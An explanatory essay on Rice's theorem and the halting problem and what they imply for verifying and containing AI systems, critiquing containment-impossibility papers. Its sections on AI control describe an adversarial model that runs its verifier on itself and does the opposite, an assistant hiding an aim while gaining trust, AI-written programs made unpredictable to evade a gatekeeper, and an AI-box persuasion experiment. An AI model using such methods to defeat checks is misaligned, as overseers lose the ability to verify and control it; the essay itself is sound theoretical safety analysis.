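# Whether the behaviour of general AI systems can be verified and controlled, given the limits of computability

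## Decidability, program properties and Rice's theorem

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Stephen Kleene, Emil Post and Alan Turing founded it in the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Much of it concerns programs that examine other programs. One of its central results is Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

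Rice's theorem is now often cited in arguments about artificial intelligence. An AI system runs as a program, and its developers want to know before release that it will do no harm. Several authors infer from the theorem that nobody can know this about a sufficiently general system. Others reply that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs and does not rule out such knowledge about particular or specially built ones. Judging between these views requires both the exact statement of the theorem and its proof, because the proof shows which programs cause the difficulty.

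For example, a heavy automatic door might close off a loading bay, and it must never open while a person is in the bay. Once a second, a sensor records "occupied" or "clear". The controller is a program that receives the list of all readings so far and returns OPEN or SHUT. Only OPEN moves the door, so the door stays shut if the program returns nothing. The controller is safe if it never returns OPEN on a list whose latest reading is "occupied". Analysing the program cannot establish whether the sensor detects every person. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen and that any violation shows after finitely many steps. If the controller is unsafe, it returns OPEN on some finite list of readings that ends in "occupied".

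### Programs as data

One program can examine another because a program is a text. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes machines with a finite table of rules and a tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol. A rule specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, given the machine's current state and the symbol under its reading head. Turing also devised a code that turns the whole table into a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a version in which state number 2 becomes the letters DAA, a blank square becomes D, a move to the right becomes R, and digits then replace the letters (1 for A, 3 for D, 5 for R). The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, leave the square blank, move right and go to state 2" becomes DADDRDAA, then 31335311.

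A machine's code number can be written on another machine's tape. Turing used this to construct a universal machine, which can imitate any machine whose code is on its tape. One stretch of the tape holds the rules of the machine to imitate, and another holds a running record of that machine's tape contents, head position and state. The universal machine looks up the rule that fits the latest entry in the record, writes the next entry, and repeats. A computer that loads and runs software works in much the same way.

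Turing machines have unlimited tape and unlimited time, which no real computer has, so a problem that no Turing machine can solve is also beyond any real computer. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can solve any problem that an algorithm can solve. Given the thesis, a proof about Turing machines applies to algorithms in general, and one can speak of "programs" without naming the language.

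### The halting problem

A yes-or-no question about inputs of some kind is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the correct answer on every such input. Whether a number is prime is decidable, because trial division halts with the correct answer on every number. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. It is undecidable, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual short proof.

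Suppose that some procedure H decides the halting problem. A new program, q, can then use H as follows. When q receives the text of a program p, it calls H to find out whether p would halt on its own text. If H returns yes, q enters an endless loop. If H returns no, q halts. Now suppose that q runs on its own text. If q halts, then H must have returned no, which means that q does not halt. If q runs for ever, then H must have returned yes, which means that q halts. Both cases are contradictory, and the argument assumed only that H exists, so no such procedure can exist, however large or ingenious.

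Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with this result, contains neither the argument nor the word "halt", according to Hamkins and Nenu. Turing designed his machines to print digits forever. Kleene gave the self-referential proof in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis put the phrase "halting problem" into print in 1958. Turing did prove that the printing problem, which asks whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, is undecidable. The door example is closer to this problem than to the halting problem, with OPEN as the symbol.

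The halting and printing problems are equally hard, because each translates into the other. Any program can be altered to print a special mark when it would have halted, and at no other time. On any input, the altered program prints the mark exactly if the original halts. Logicians call a computable translation of this kind a reduction. A reduction of one problem to another shows that the second is at least as hard as the first, because a method for solving the second could be applied to the translated questions to solve the first. Since no method can decide whether any given program halts, none can decide whether it prints the mark.

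Although no algorithm decides the halting problem, running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does. The set of program–input pairs that halt is therefore recursively enumerable, which means that some algorithm halts and answers yes on exactly the members of the set and may run for ever on other inputs. The set of pairs that run for ever is not recursively enumerable. If it were, one could run the algorithms for both sets side by side until one of them answered yes, and this would decide the halting problem.

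Some endless runs, however, are easy to recognise. If a program returns to exactly the same configuration, it will repeat forever, and a monitor that records earlier configurations can detect this. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the difficult cases are programs that run forever without repeating, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that may not exist.

### The theorem and its proof

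A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, so that two programs with the same behaviour both have it or both lack it. Door safety is semantic, because a controller rewritten in another language is exactly as safe as before if it returns the same commands on the same lists. "Contains a loop" is syntactic, because it depends on the program's text, and an algorithm can check it by reading that text. Here, "what a program does" means which output, if any, it returns for each input, regardless of how many steps it takes. Arbital's *Rice's Theorem* gives the example of halting within five steps, which is a property of the machine rather than of the function it computes. Anyone can check it by running the program for five steps.

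A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. Safety is non-trivial because a controller that always returns SHUT is safe and one that always returns OPEN is unsafe. The property "returns a command on zero or more lists" is trivial because every program has it.

Rice's theorem, as now usually stated, is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. Rice (1953) proved the original version, which concerns sets of numbers, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. A program that lists the members of a set describes that set. If some recursively enumerable sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine from such descriptions which sets have the property.

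The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* is a reduction from a special case of halting: does program e halt when its input is its own text? This case is undecidable too, since the program q above never called H on anything else. Let P be any non-trivial semantic property, and suppose that an algorithm D decides it. Consider the silent program, which runs for ever on every input and returns nothing. Assume for the moment that the silent program lacks P. Some other program, a, must have P, because P is non-trivial. Now, for any program e, write a new program T that works as follows on an input y:

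1. Put y aside and run e on the text of e.
2. If that run ever ends, throw away its result, run a on y, and return whatever a returns.

If e halts on its own text, T always finishes step 1 and then behaves exactly like a, so T has P. If e does not halt on its own text, T never finishes step 1 on any input, so it behaves exactly like the silent program and lacks P. Since the text of T can be written mechanically, without running T, we could use D on that text to decide whether e halts on its own text. No algorithm can decide this, so D cannot exist.

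If the silent program has P instead, the same argument applies to the opposite property, "lacks P". An algorithm that decided P would also decide "lacks P" once its yes and no answers were swapped.

Door safety requires this exchange because a controller that never returns a command never opens the door, and so is safe. The behaviour after step 1 must therefore come from an unsafe controller. Given e, we can write a controller that receives a list of readings, runs e on e's own text, and returns OPEN if the run ends. If the run ends, the controller returns OPEN on every list, including those that end in "occupied", and is unsafe. If the run never ends, the door stays shut and the controller is safe. An algorithm that correctly sorted all controllers into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem.

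An engineer may well object that a controller which hangs is broken anyway and should never come up for inspection. So admit only controllers that always return a command, and change the construction. On a list of n readings, the new controller runs e on its own text for n steps and no more. It returns OPEN if the run has ended by then and SHUT if it has not. This controller always answers. It is nevertheless unsafe exactly if e halts, because some list that ends in "occupied" is longer than the number of steps e needs. Safety is therefore undecidable even among controllers that never hang. Rice reached the corresponding conclusion for his sets, and he added that a further restriction to primitive recursive functions brings no improvement. (These are functions computable by programs that set a limit on every loop before they enter it.)

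### Every controller, this controller, a controller of one's own

No one would write the controllers in that proof to operate a real door, but they matter because the algorithm D has to classify every controller. A computer science text from Harvey Mudd College explains that words such as "decidable" and "computable" concern families of tasks that one algorithm handles uniformly, not a single task with a yes-or-no answer. People tend to confuse three questions: whether one algorithm can judge every controller, whether anyone can judge a particular controller, and whether someone can write a controller and know that it is safe. Rice's theorem shows that the answer to the first is no, and it has no bearing on the other two.

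The safety of a single controller is never undecidable in the technical sense, because the controller is either safe or not, and one of two one-line programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer. People may lack a proof of which program is right. The proof is trivial for a controller that always returns SHUT, but it can be very hard for others. Suppose a controller, given a list of n readings, tests whether the even number 2n + 2 is the sum of two primes, and returns OPEN if it is not. This controller is safe exactly if every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since the eighteenth century. Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether someone will prove or refute the conjecture. Rice himself allowed for solving individual cases, writing directly after his plain-language reading of the theorem, "Of course there will exist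 special methods for particular functions."

Writing a controller that one knows to be safe is easier still. Suppose a controller returns SHUT if the latest reading is "occupied", and otherwise runs program X and returns its result. This controller is safe whatever X is, even if nobody can say whether X halts, because on every list that ends in "occupied" it returns SHUT without running X. Its programmer settled the reason for its safety first and wrote the program to fit, whereas the algorithm D would have to find such a reason, or establish that there is none, for any program it was given.

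This guard also preserves every good behaviour. If X is already a safe controller and always returns a command, it returns SHUT on every list that ends in "occupied", so the guarded version does exactly what X does. Every safe behaviour of this kind therefore has at least one text whose safety anybody can see, even though no algorithm can pick out all the texts that produce safe behaviour. The door is a favourable case because its requirement can be written as a test on the latest reading. Rice's theorem does not determine how many other requirements allow anything similar.

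### Sound verifiers that may answer "don't know"

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a property and returns a verdict on whether the system has the property. It is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. Among controllers that always answer, a verifier that tests each controller on a thousand lists of readings and certifies any that pass them all is complete, since a safe controller passes every test, but it is not sound, because the door may open on an untested list. A verifier that certifies a controller only if its text begins with the guard described above is sound but not complete, because it does not certify the controller that always returns SHUT.

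Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always halts and is both sound and complete. Dropping completeness removes the obstacle. The verifier that looks for the guard halts on every text, returning "safe" if it finds the guard and "don't know" otherwise. On the controllers built from e, it returns "don't know" whether or not e halts, so the reduction cannot use its verdict to decide halting. A verifier that returns "don't know" on everything is also sound, so the usefulness of a sound verifier depends on how many of the controllers that engineers actually write it can certify.

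A verifier with no time limit can eventually detect every unsafe door controller, but it cannot confirm every safe one. According to Arbital, Rice's theorem leaves room for one-sided procedures, which confirm in finite time that a program has a property but may never answer if it lacks it. For the door, such a procedure runs the controller on all possible lists in parallel, a few steps at a time, until it returns OPEN on a list that ends in "occupied". The unsafe controllers are therefore recursively enumerable. The safe ones are not, because running a search for each side by side would then decide safety, which the reduction has already ruled out. This follows from a more general result of Rice's: if a recursively enumerable class of the kind he studied contains the empty set, it contains every recursively enumerable set. Here the silent program, which produces nothing, corresponds to the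 empty set.

Formal proof has the same limit. An algorithm can list all the proofs in a fixed formal system. If the system proves only true statements about controllers, then some safe controller has no proof of its safety in that system. Otherwise, listing the proofs would recursively enumerate the safe controllers, which is impossible. A stronger system may prove that this controller is safe, but there will be other safe controllers whose safety it cannot prove.

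For any sound verifier V of door safety, one can even construct a safe controller that V fails to certify. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain and use its own text. Write a controller that ignores its readings, runs V on its own text, returns OPEN if V certifies it, and returns SHUT if V gives any other verdict. If V certified this controller, the door would open on an occupied bay, and V would not be sound. So V does not certify it, and the door never opens. Anyone who knows that V is sound can therefore conclude that the controller is safe and add it to the controllers that V certifies. This gives a slightly better verifier that is still sound, but the same construction then produces another safe controller that the new verifier fails to certify. Arbital sketches a second proof of Rice's theorem from a fact closely related to Kleene's theorem: every computable way of altering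 programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged, whereas an algorithm that decided P would make it possible to turn every program that has P into one that lacks it, and vice versa.

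## The argument that no program can decide whether an AI system will do harm

The controllers in the proof of Rice's theorem run another program and open the door if that program ever ends. A well-known argument about artificial intelligence has the same form, but its program harms people instead of opening a door. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use this argument to claim that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They take the term "superintelligence" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. Their theorem is correct, but the claim in the paper's title does not follow from it.

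### From halting to harm

In the paper's model, a superintelligent machine has a program R, which receives the state of the world as its input D. The machine acts on the world according to the output, R(D). The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Locking the machine up permanently therefore does not count as containing it.

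Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two problems. The harming problem is to decide, for any program R and input D, whether R(D) harms humans. The control problem is to let R(D) run if it is harmless and to disable it if it is not. Their procedure for the control problem starts by solving the harming problem, so they conclude that containment is impossible if the harming problem is undecidable.

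"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" uses a reduction from the halting problem to prove that the harming problem, deciding whether a program will harm people, is undecidable. Suppose that a procedure called Harm solves the harming problem. The program HaltHarm takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans, an operation that harms people and takes a finite time. T has no contact with the outside world, so running it does no harm. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T halts on I. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would determine whether T halts on I, for every T and I, which no procedure can do.

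The proof holds, and it makes the verifier's task easier than it would be in reality because it treats harm as a single, unmistakable operation. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the goal of maximising happiness destroys all life and runs simulations of happy thoughts instead. The theorem does not cover the further problem of recognising that kind of harm.

The paper also claims that any solution to the harming problem must simulate R(D) in isolation. This is mistaken. A few lines of text were enough to establish that the guarded door controller was safe, and nobody had to run program X. The theorem does not depend on the claim, because the reduction rules out every procedure that would solve the harming problem, whether or not it works by simulation.

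### What a universal machine adds

To extend this result from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R and D are arbitrarily complex. R must then be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, D must include every input that a universal machine can run, and R's programming language must contain HarmHumans. They describe the superintelligent machine as a superset of the Turing machines and conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

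A universal machine is still one program, however, and its ability to imitate other programs does not determine whether it can do harm. For example, a universal machine could run any program it receives in an isolated part of its memory and display the result as a number. Its language may well contain HarmHumans, but its own text never calls that operation. Anyone who reads the text can see that the machine is harmless in the sense of the model.

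HaltHarm is also a single program, yet no algorithm can decide which inputs make it do harm. Knowing exactly which program is running is therefore not always enough to answer the question for all its inputs. HaltHarm is difficult because the result of a computation it imitates can trigger the harmful operation, which cannot happen in the display machine. The paper's assumption allows both designs.

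No algorithm can sort even just the universal machines into harmful and harmless, although some of them are easy to judge. Suppose the display machine also has a background process that runs T on I and calls HarmHumans if the run ends. The machine is still universal, and it does harm if and only if T halts on I, so judging every such machine would require solving the halting problem. The paper's formal conclusion, that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem, is correct. But the claim in its title would follow only if every superintelligence were a hard instance.

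Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made a related objection in February 2021. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have verified far larger programs, including an operating system. As for the universal machine, CSER replies that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do.

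Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but think it useless for a superintelligence. Such a system, they argue, will use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any algorithm) and take the state of the world as its input, because problems such as epidemics and climate change require it. Neither feature by itself prevents verification. One can write the controller that always returns SHUT in a Turing-complete language, and the guarded controller is safe on every input. The difficulty of the tasks is a more serious problem, since a system that is useful against an epidemic may have to take actions that no simple test can screen, but this is a conjecture about engineering that the theorem does not support.

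The paper also suggests that a superintelligence must be harder to analyse than small busy beaver candidates because it is much larger. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among all halting machines with the same number of states, leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape, and even very small candidates are extremely hard to analyse. But a program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. Adding a million lines of unused code to the controller that always returns SHUT would not make it any harder to judge, while the controller whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture is hard to judge even though it is only a few lines long.

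CSER's advice to avoid arbitrary subroutines is harder to follow if an AI system writes and runs programs as it works. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies an assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper cannot choose which programs it receives, and must decide from the text of each one whether to let it run. CSER also remarks that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and Pérez-Acle's simulations support this. Of 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one among those whose behaviour he could determine. This is less reassuring if the programs come from an AI system with a goal that the gatekeeper would block, since such a system might deliberately write unpredictable programs.

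Some recent papers still draw conclusions about individual programs from results about a class of programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify a system expressive enough to be a genuine general intelligence, yet he allows that one can verify a single fixed system at one moment. According to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave undecidably. But a single system cannot be undecidable in the technical sense. Researchers also disagree about which traits of AI systems raise an undecidable question. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, denies that Rice's theorem can in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

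### A model that consults its own verifier

A second form of the argument does not use HaltHarm and derives a contradiction directly from the verifier. Melo, Máximo and colleagues first gave it in a preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), and then in a journal article, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that someone has already written human values into a judge, a program that approves or rejects any output given the input that led to it. The judge approves at least one output for every input and rejects at least one output for at least one input. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output on every input.

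Suppose that a verifier V always determines correctly whether a model is aligned. An adversarial model can then run V on the model's own code and do the opposite of the verdict:

1. If V returns "aligned", the model gives a rejected output on the input that has one, and so it is misaligned.
2. If V returns "misaligned", the model gives an approved output on every input, and so it is aligned. It can find these outputs by trying one after another on the judge until the judge approves.

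V is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier exists. (The preprint misprints the second verdict as "aligned", which the journal version corrects.)

A program usually obtains its own complete text by storing an incomplete copy and filling in the rest when it runs. A complete stored copy would have to include another copy of itself, and so on without end. The programmer first writes a template with one gap: "Let x be the text [gap]. Put x, in quotation marks, into the gap in x, and call the result w. Run V on w." The programmer then fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks. When the finished program runs, x is the template with its gap still open. Filling that gap with x in quotation marks reproduces the finished program exactly, so w is the program's own text. Programmers call a program that prints its own text in this way a quine, and Kleene's recursion theorem extends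 the method to any computation that uses the text. Melo and colleagues also mention a more direct method, in which a program on an ordinary computer copies the part of memory that holds its code.

The adversary includes V's code, so each verifier has its own adversary, and no single model defeats every verifier. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, makes the same point about programs that test for halting and may answer "I don't know". Every such tester fails on infinitely many cases, but no case is hard for every tester, because a new tester can always include the right answer for that case. The same holds for alignment, and Melo and colleagues do not conclude that aligned AI is impossible. They propose building models from parts with proven properties and requiring that the models always halt.

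### How much a cautious container must refuse

Both forms of the argument assume a verifier that is sound and complete, but a container only needs to be sound. In the model of Alfonseca and colleagues, for example, a container could admit only programs whose text contains no call to HarmHumans. This check always halts and never admits a harmful program, though it refuses some harmless ones, such as a program that would call HarmHumans only after a search that never ends. The usefulness of a sound container therefore depends on how much it has to refuse.

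Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules for certifying safety, if a machine can check its certificates, fails to certify infinitely many safe programs. He also shows that a checker n bits long fails to certify some safe program of roughly n bits. That program works like the door controller that opens only if its verifier certifies it. It searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was less than 950 characters longer than its checker. No checker certified the program aimed at it, and none of the programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps.

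Users lose little when a checker rejects a program that only searches for its own certificate. A program that a checker rejects may also have an equivalent that it accepts, as the guarded door controller illustrated. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions for his simple machine, and his sound methods certified 98.2% of them for safety without a mistake. A cruder rule, which excludes the forbidden operation from the text, did worse as systems grew, admitting 71.9% of the safe finite models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. These programs and models are very unlike AI systems, and he does not claim that the rates carry over to deployed agents.

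He also restates the gatekeeper's task without the demand for completeness. The gatekeeper must admit some programs, must refuse others, and may do either with the rest. A gatekeeper that always answers can meet both obligations if and only if some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, similarly admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. For a container of AI systems, the difficulty would be to show that such a set includes the systems people need. That depends on which systems they need, not on Rice's theorem.

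Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a different compromise in the 2021 version of their paper, where they write that a container would at best have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. A sound container, though, can avoid the dangerous error of passing a harmful machine by refusing any machine it cannot show to be harmless. The first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), contains the same proof but does not mention approximate solutions.

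Whether the error rate can be arbitrarily small is also less certain than the sentence suggests. Valmari shows that for halting the answer depends on the programming language. He imagines a variant of C++ in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Almost every program in this language halts at once, so testers can achieve any failure rate above zero, however small. In a language that lets programs carry raw data at maximum density, however, a tester that never gives a wrong answer must answer "I don't know" for at least a fixed positive proportion of programs once they are long enough, and this minimum is the same for every such tester. Both results count all possible programs equally, so neither gives a rate for the AI systems that people build.

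### Prediction, containment and control

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. She argues that complete control is unattainable, and gives the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues as one of five reasons. Under her definition, an AI whose actions can't be fully predicted can't be completely controlled. But it can be possible to ensure that a system is safe without fully predicting what it will do. The guarded door controller, for example, is safe whatever program X does.

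The theorem rules out any procedure that correctly predicts, for every program and input, whether harm will follow. It applies to containment only if containment means correctly classifying every program as harmful or harmless before it runs, as in the paper's control procedure. The paper's definition of a containable machine is looser, and a much simpler container satisfies it. This container runs R(D) one step at a time and stops it whenever the next step is a call to HarmHumans. It leaves harmless runs unchanged and stops harmful ones before the harmful step. It does not solve the harming problem, because it does not determine whether a run still in progress will eventually cause harm.

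Haider reads the proof as showing that an effective container would have to simulate the AI's behaviour in all possible scenarios, but the container described above predicts only the next step. It works only because harm in the model is a single recognisable operation. A real container would have to recognise a harmful action before it took effect, and some harm results from many actions that each look innocent. These are serious obstacles to containment, but they do not follow from the halting problem. Haider recommends monitoring, human oversight and other forms of risk management instead of pursuing complete control. There may be good reasons for that policy, but the theorem does not show that guarantees about a particular system are impossible.

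Public accounts of the paper went further than its theorem. The Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, published a summary titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which says the team showed it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". The narrower result, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world, appears only near the end. The summary omits the paper's remark about approximate solutions. The paper's abstract limits the claim to "total" containment, a word missing from the 2016 abstract, but the paper's title has no such limit.

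In the same summary, Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, says that if the containment algorithm has not finished, nobody can know whether it is still analysing the threat or has already stopped to contain the AI. He concludes that this makes the algorithm unusable. A deadline would remove the uncertainty. The algorithm could keep the AI disabled during the analysis and refuse to run it if it had not been cleared by a fixed time. The algorithm would then always reach a decision, but it would refuse some harmless systems.

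## Which traits of an AI system Rice's theorem covers

The proof that harm is undecidable reduces the halting problem directly to the problem of deciding harm, without using Rice's theorem. But in the 2016 version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem for two properties, "harm humans" and "display superintelligence", and infer that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They state the theorem for every property that some programs have and others lack, omitting the condition that the property must be semantic. Without that condition the theorem would be false. For example, some Turing machines have at most ten states and others have more, but counting a machine's states is enough to decide whether it has this property.

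Rice's theorem therefore covers harmfulness or intelligence only if these properties are semantic. Fox concludes in a 2024 paper that they probably are not.

### Fox's account of traits

Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait, and a machine has the trait if it belongs to the set. Machines that compute the same function form a machine class. A trait is semantic if, for every machine class, either all the machines in the class have it or none do. Fox calls all other traits syntactic, a term he uses for running time and memory use as well as for features of a program's text.

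Combining semantic traits with "and" or "or" gives another semantic trait, so by Rice's theorem any combination of purely behavioural requirements is undecidable unless it is trivial. A non-trivial trait can be decidable only if it is syntactic.

Some syntactic traits are undecidable too. Consider the trait of being a safe door controller whose text begins with a comment. It is syntactic, because deleting the comment removes the trait without changing the behaviour. But anyone can add a comment to any controller, so an algorithm that decided this trait would also decide safety. (Fox's own proof that such traits exist has a gap, since it treats a separate algorithm for each number of states as if it were one algorithm for all numbers.)

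Fox gives a second condition for decidability. He divides each trait into a semantic part, which contains the machines whose whole class has the trait, and a syntactic part, which contains the rest. If neither part is empty and the syntactic part is finite, the trait is undecidable. An example is the set of all safe controllers plus one particular unsafe controller. An algorithm that decided membership of this set could be corrected for the exception, and would then decide safety. The same correction works for any finite number of exceptions.

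Both conditions are necessary for decidability, and Fox gives no sufficient one. The second also excludes very little. A programmer can add idle code to any program without changing its outputs, so a behavioural rule with one exception usually has infinitely many.

### Intelligence, morality and containment

Fox argues that speed is part of intelligence. He suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each query, however good its answers were. He conjectures that every intelligent machine answers within some computable time limit that depends on the length of the input. A trait that requires such a limit is not semantic, because adding idle loops to a machine can slow it beyond any limit without changing its outputs.

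He makes the same conjecture about moral machines. In his example, an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. A machine that takes too long to decide in almost every such case is not moral, whatever it would eventually have decided. Superintelligence also requires speed, since a superintelligent machine must outplay people at bullet chess.

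Under Fox's definition, a contained machine does not leak dangerous information through its outputs or through the way it computes them. One machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it and then compute a harmless function, while a second computes the same function without ever writing the secret. Their outputs are identical, but anyone watching the first machine's memory could read the secret. Fox accepts that containment would be semantic, and so undecidable, if it concerned outputs alone, and he reads Alfonseca and colleagues as treating it that way.

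If these definitions are right, Rice's theorem does not apply to any of the four traits. But a time limit gives little reason to accept Fox's further suggestion that superintelligence "may well be decidable". Suppose some moral machine, a, meets its limit with time to spare. For any program e, we can construct a machine that receives an input of length n and runs e on e's own text for n steps. If e has not halted by then, the machine does what a would do. Otherwise it does something plainly immoral. So if e never halts, the new machine always acts like a and is only slightly slower, and if e halts, the new machine acts immorally on every sufficiently long input. An algorithm that recognised moral machines would therefore solve the halting problem, provided that the limit leaves room for the extra steps and that taking them is not itself immoral. A similar construction works for intelligence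 if a machine that returns nonsense on all long inputs does not count as intelligent.

Fox hopes his second condition might settle whether morality is decidable. It cannot do so if his conjecture is true, because every machine class contains machines that are too slow, which leaves the semantic part empty.

He also expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI, tried over a chat interface to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him, and succeeded in three of five attempts. This is evidence that a gatekeeper can fail, but it doesn't bear on whether an algorithm can tell if any given machine is contained.

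### Sorting traits by what they depend on

The five traits below depend on different things, and Rice's theorem covers only the first without further conditions. The last column is about a single algorithm that would judge every program.

| Trait | What it depends on | Does Rice's theorem cover it? | Is it decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never outputs a given string | Outputs (semantic) | Yes | No |
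| Has at most a hundred layers | The system's description (structural) | No | Yes |
| Answers within a second | Running time (resource-related) | No | Yes for a fixed limit, often not for a limit that grows with the input |
| Harms a person | Outputs and circumstances (world-dependent) | Only if a fixed rule determines harm from inputs and outputs | Not under any such rule that some programs break and others keep |
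| Pursues a hidden aim | How the system produces its outputs (internal) | Not if the aim never affects an output | Depends on the definition |

"Never outputs a given string" might mean that a program never outputs a certain password. This trait is semantic, because if two programs have the same outputs, either both output the password or neither does. It is also non-trivial, because some programs output the password and others don't.

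The number of layers in a neural network is a structural trait rather than a semantic one, because adding a layer that passes its values on unchanged makes the network deeper without changing its outputs. Rice's theorem therefore does not cover this trait, which can be determined by counting the layers.

"Answers within a second" is also decidable, because a given computer can run only a fixed number of steps in a second, and a program can read only so much of its input in that time. We can therefore check the program on every possible beginning of that length, although there may be an enormous number of them. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) gives the example of a five-step limit, where it is enough to check inputs of up to five symbols.

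Whether a machine keeps to a time limit can be undecidable when the limit grows with the input. Gajser proves this for Turing machines with several tapes whenever the limit is at least n + 1 steps for every input length n. Given a machine H, he builds a new machine that simulates H for n + 1 steps, using the input only to count them. The new machine then halts, but if H halts before then, it loops forever. It therefore keeps to the limit exactly if H never halts. For machines with a single tape, an algorithm can check a limit such as 100n + 1, but no algorithm can check limits that grow at least as fast as n log n. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it runs in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the input length.

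Whether a program harms someone depends on facts outside the program. For example, a program might read a prescription that omits the patient's age and return a dose of ten millilitres, which is safe for an adult but dangerous for a small child. Harm becomes a trait of programs only once someone sets a rule for which inputs and outputs count as harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues do this by assuming a single operation that harms people. Under such a rule, "never does harm" is a semantic trait, and Rice's theorem applies if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem then covers harm as the rule defines it, which may differ from harm to actual people. A rule about outputs alone also misses harm caused by delay, as when a car brakes correctly but too late.

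Rice's theorem covers a hidden aim only if the aim can affect the system's outputs. One assistant might answer honestly, while another does so only to gain trust until it has an opportunity to act on a different aim. If some question provides that opportunity, their outputs differ on that question, and "never acts on the hidden aim" is a semantic property once someone specifies which outputs count as acting on it. If no question does, their outputs are identical, so no semantic property distinguishes them and the theorem does not cover the difference.

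A reduction from the halting problem can still show that hidden aims are undecidable. For any program e, we can write an assistant that always gives the honest answer, but first runs e on e's own code for as many steps as the question has letters. If e halts within those steps, the assistant also starts planning for an opportunity that no question will ever provide. Its outputs are the same whether or not e halts, but it plans only if e halts. If this planning counts as pursuing an aim, and an unused planning routine in the code does not, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has a hidden aim.

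### Extending the theorem to how programs compute

The reductions above deal with one trait at a time. In *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021) prove a general theorem that covers some traits of how a program computes. They allow a program to be described by something other than its outputs, such as its running time, with a rule for when two descriptions count as equivalent. For running time, the usual rule ignores constant factors. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, produce the same sorted list but belong to different running-time classes, because on a list of n items insertion sort takes time proportional to n² and merge sort takes time proportional to n log n.

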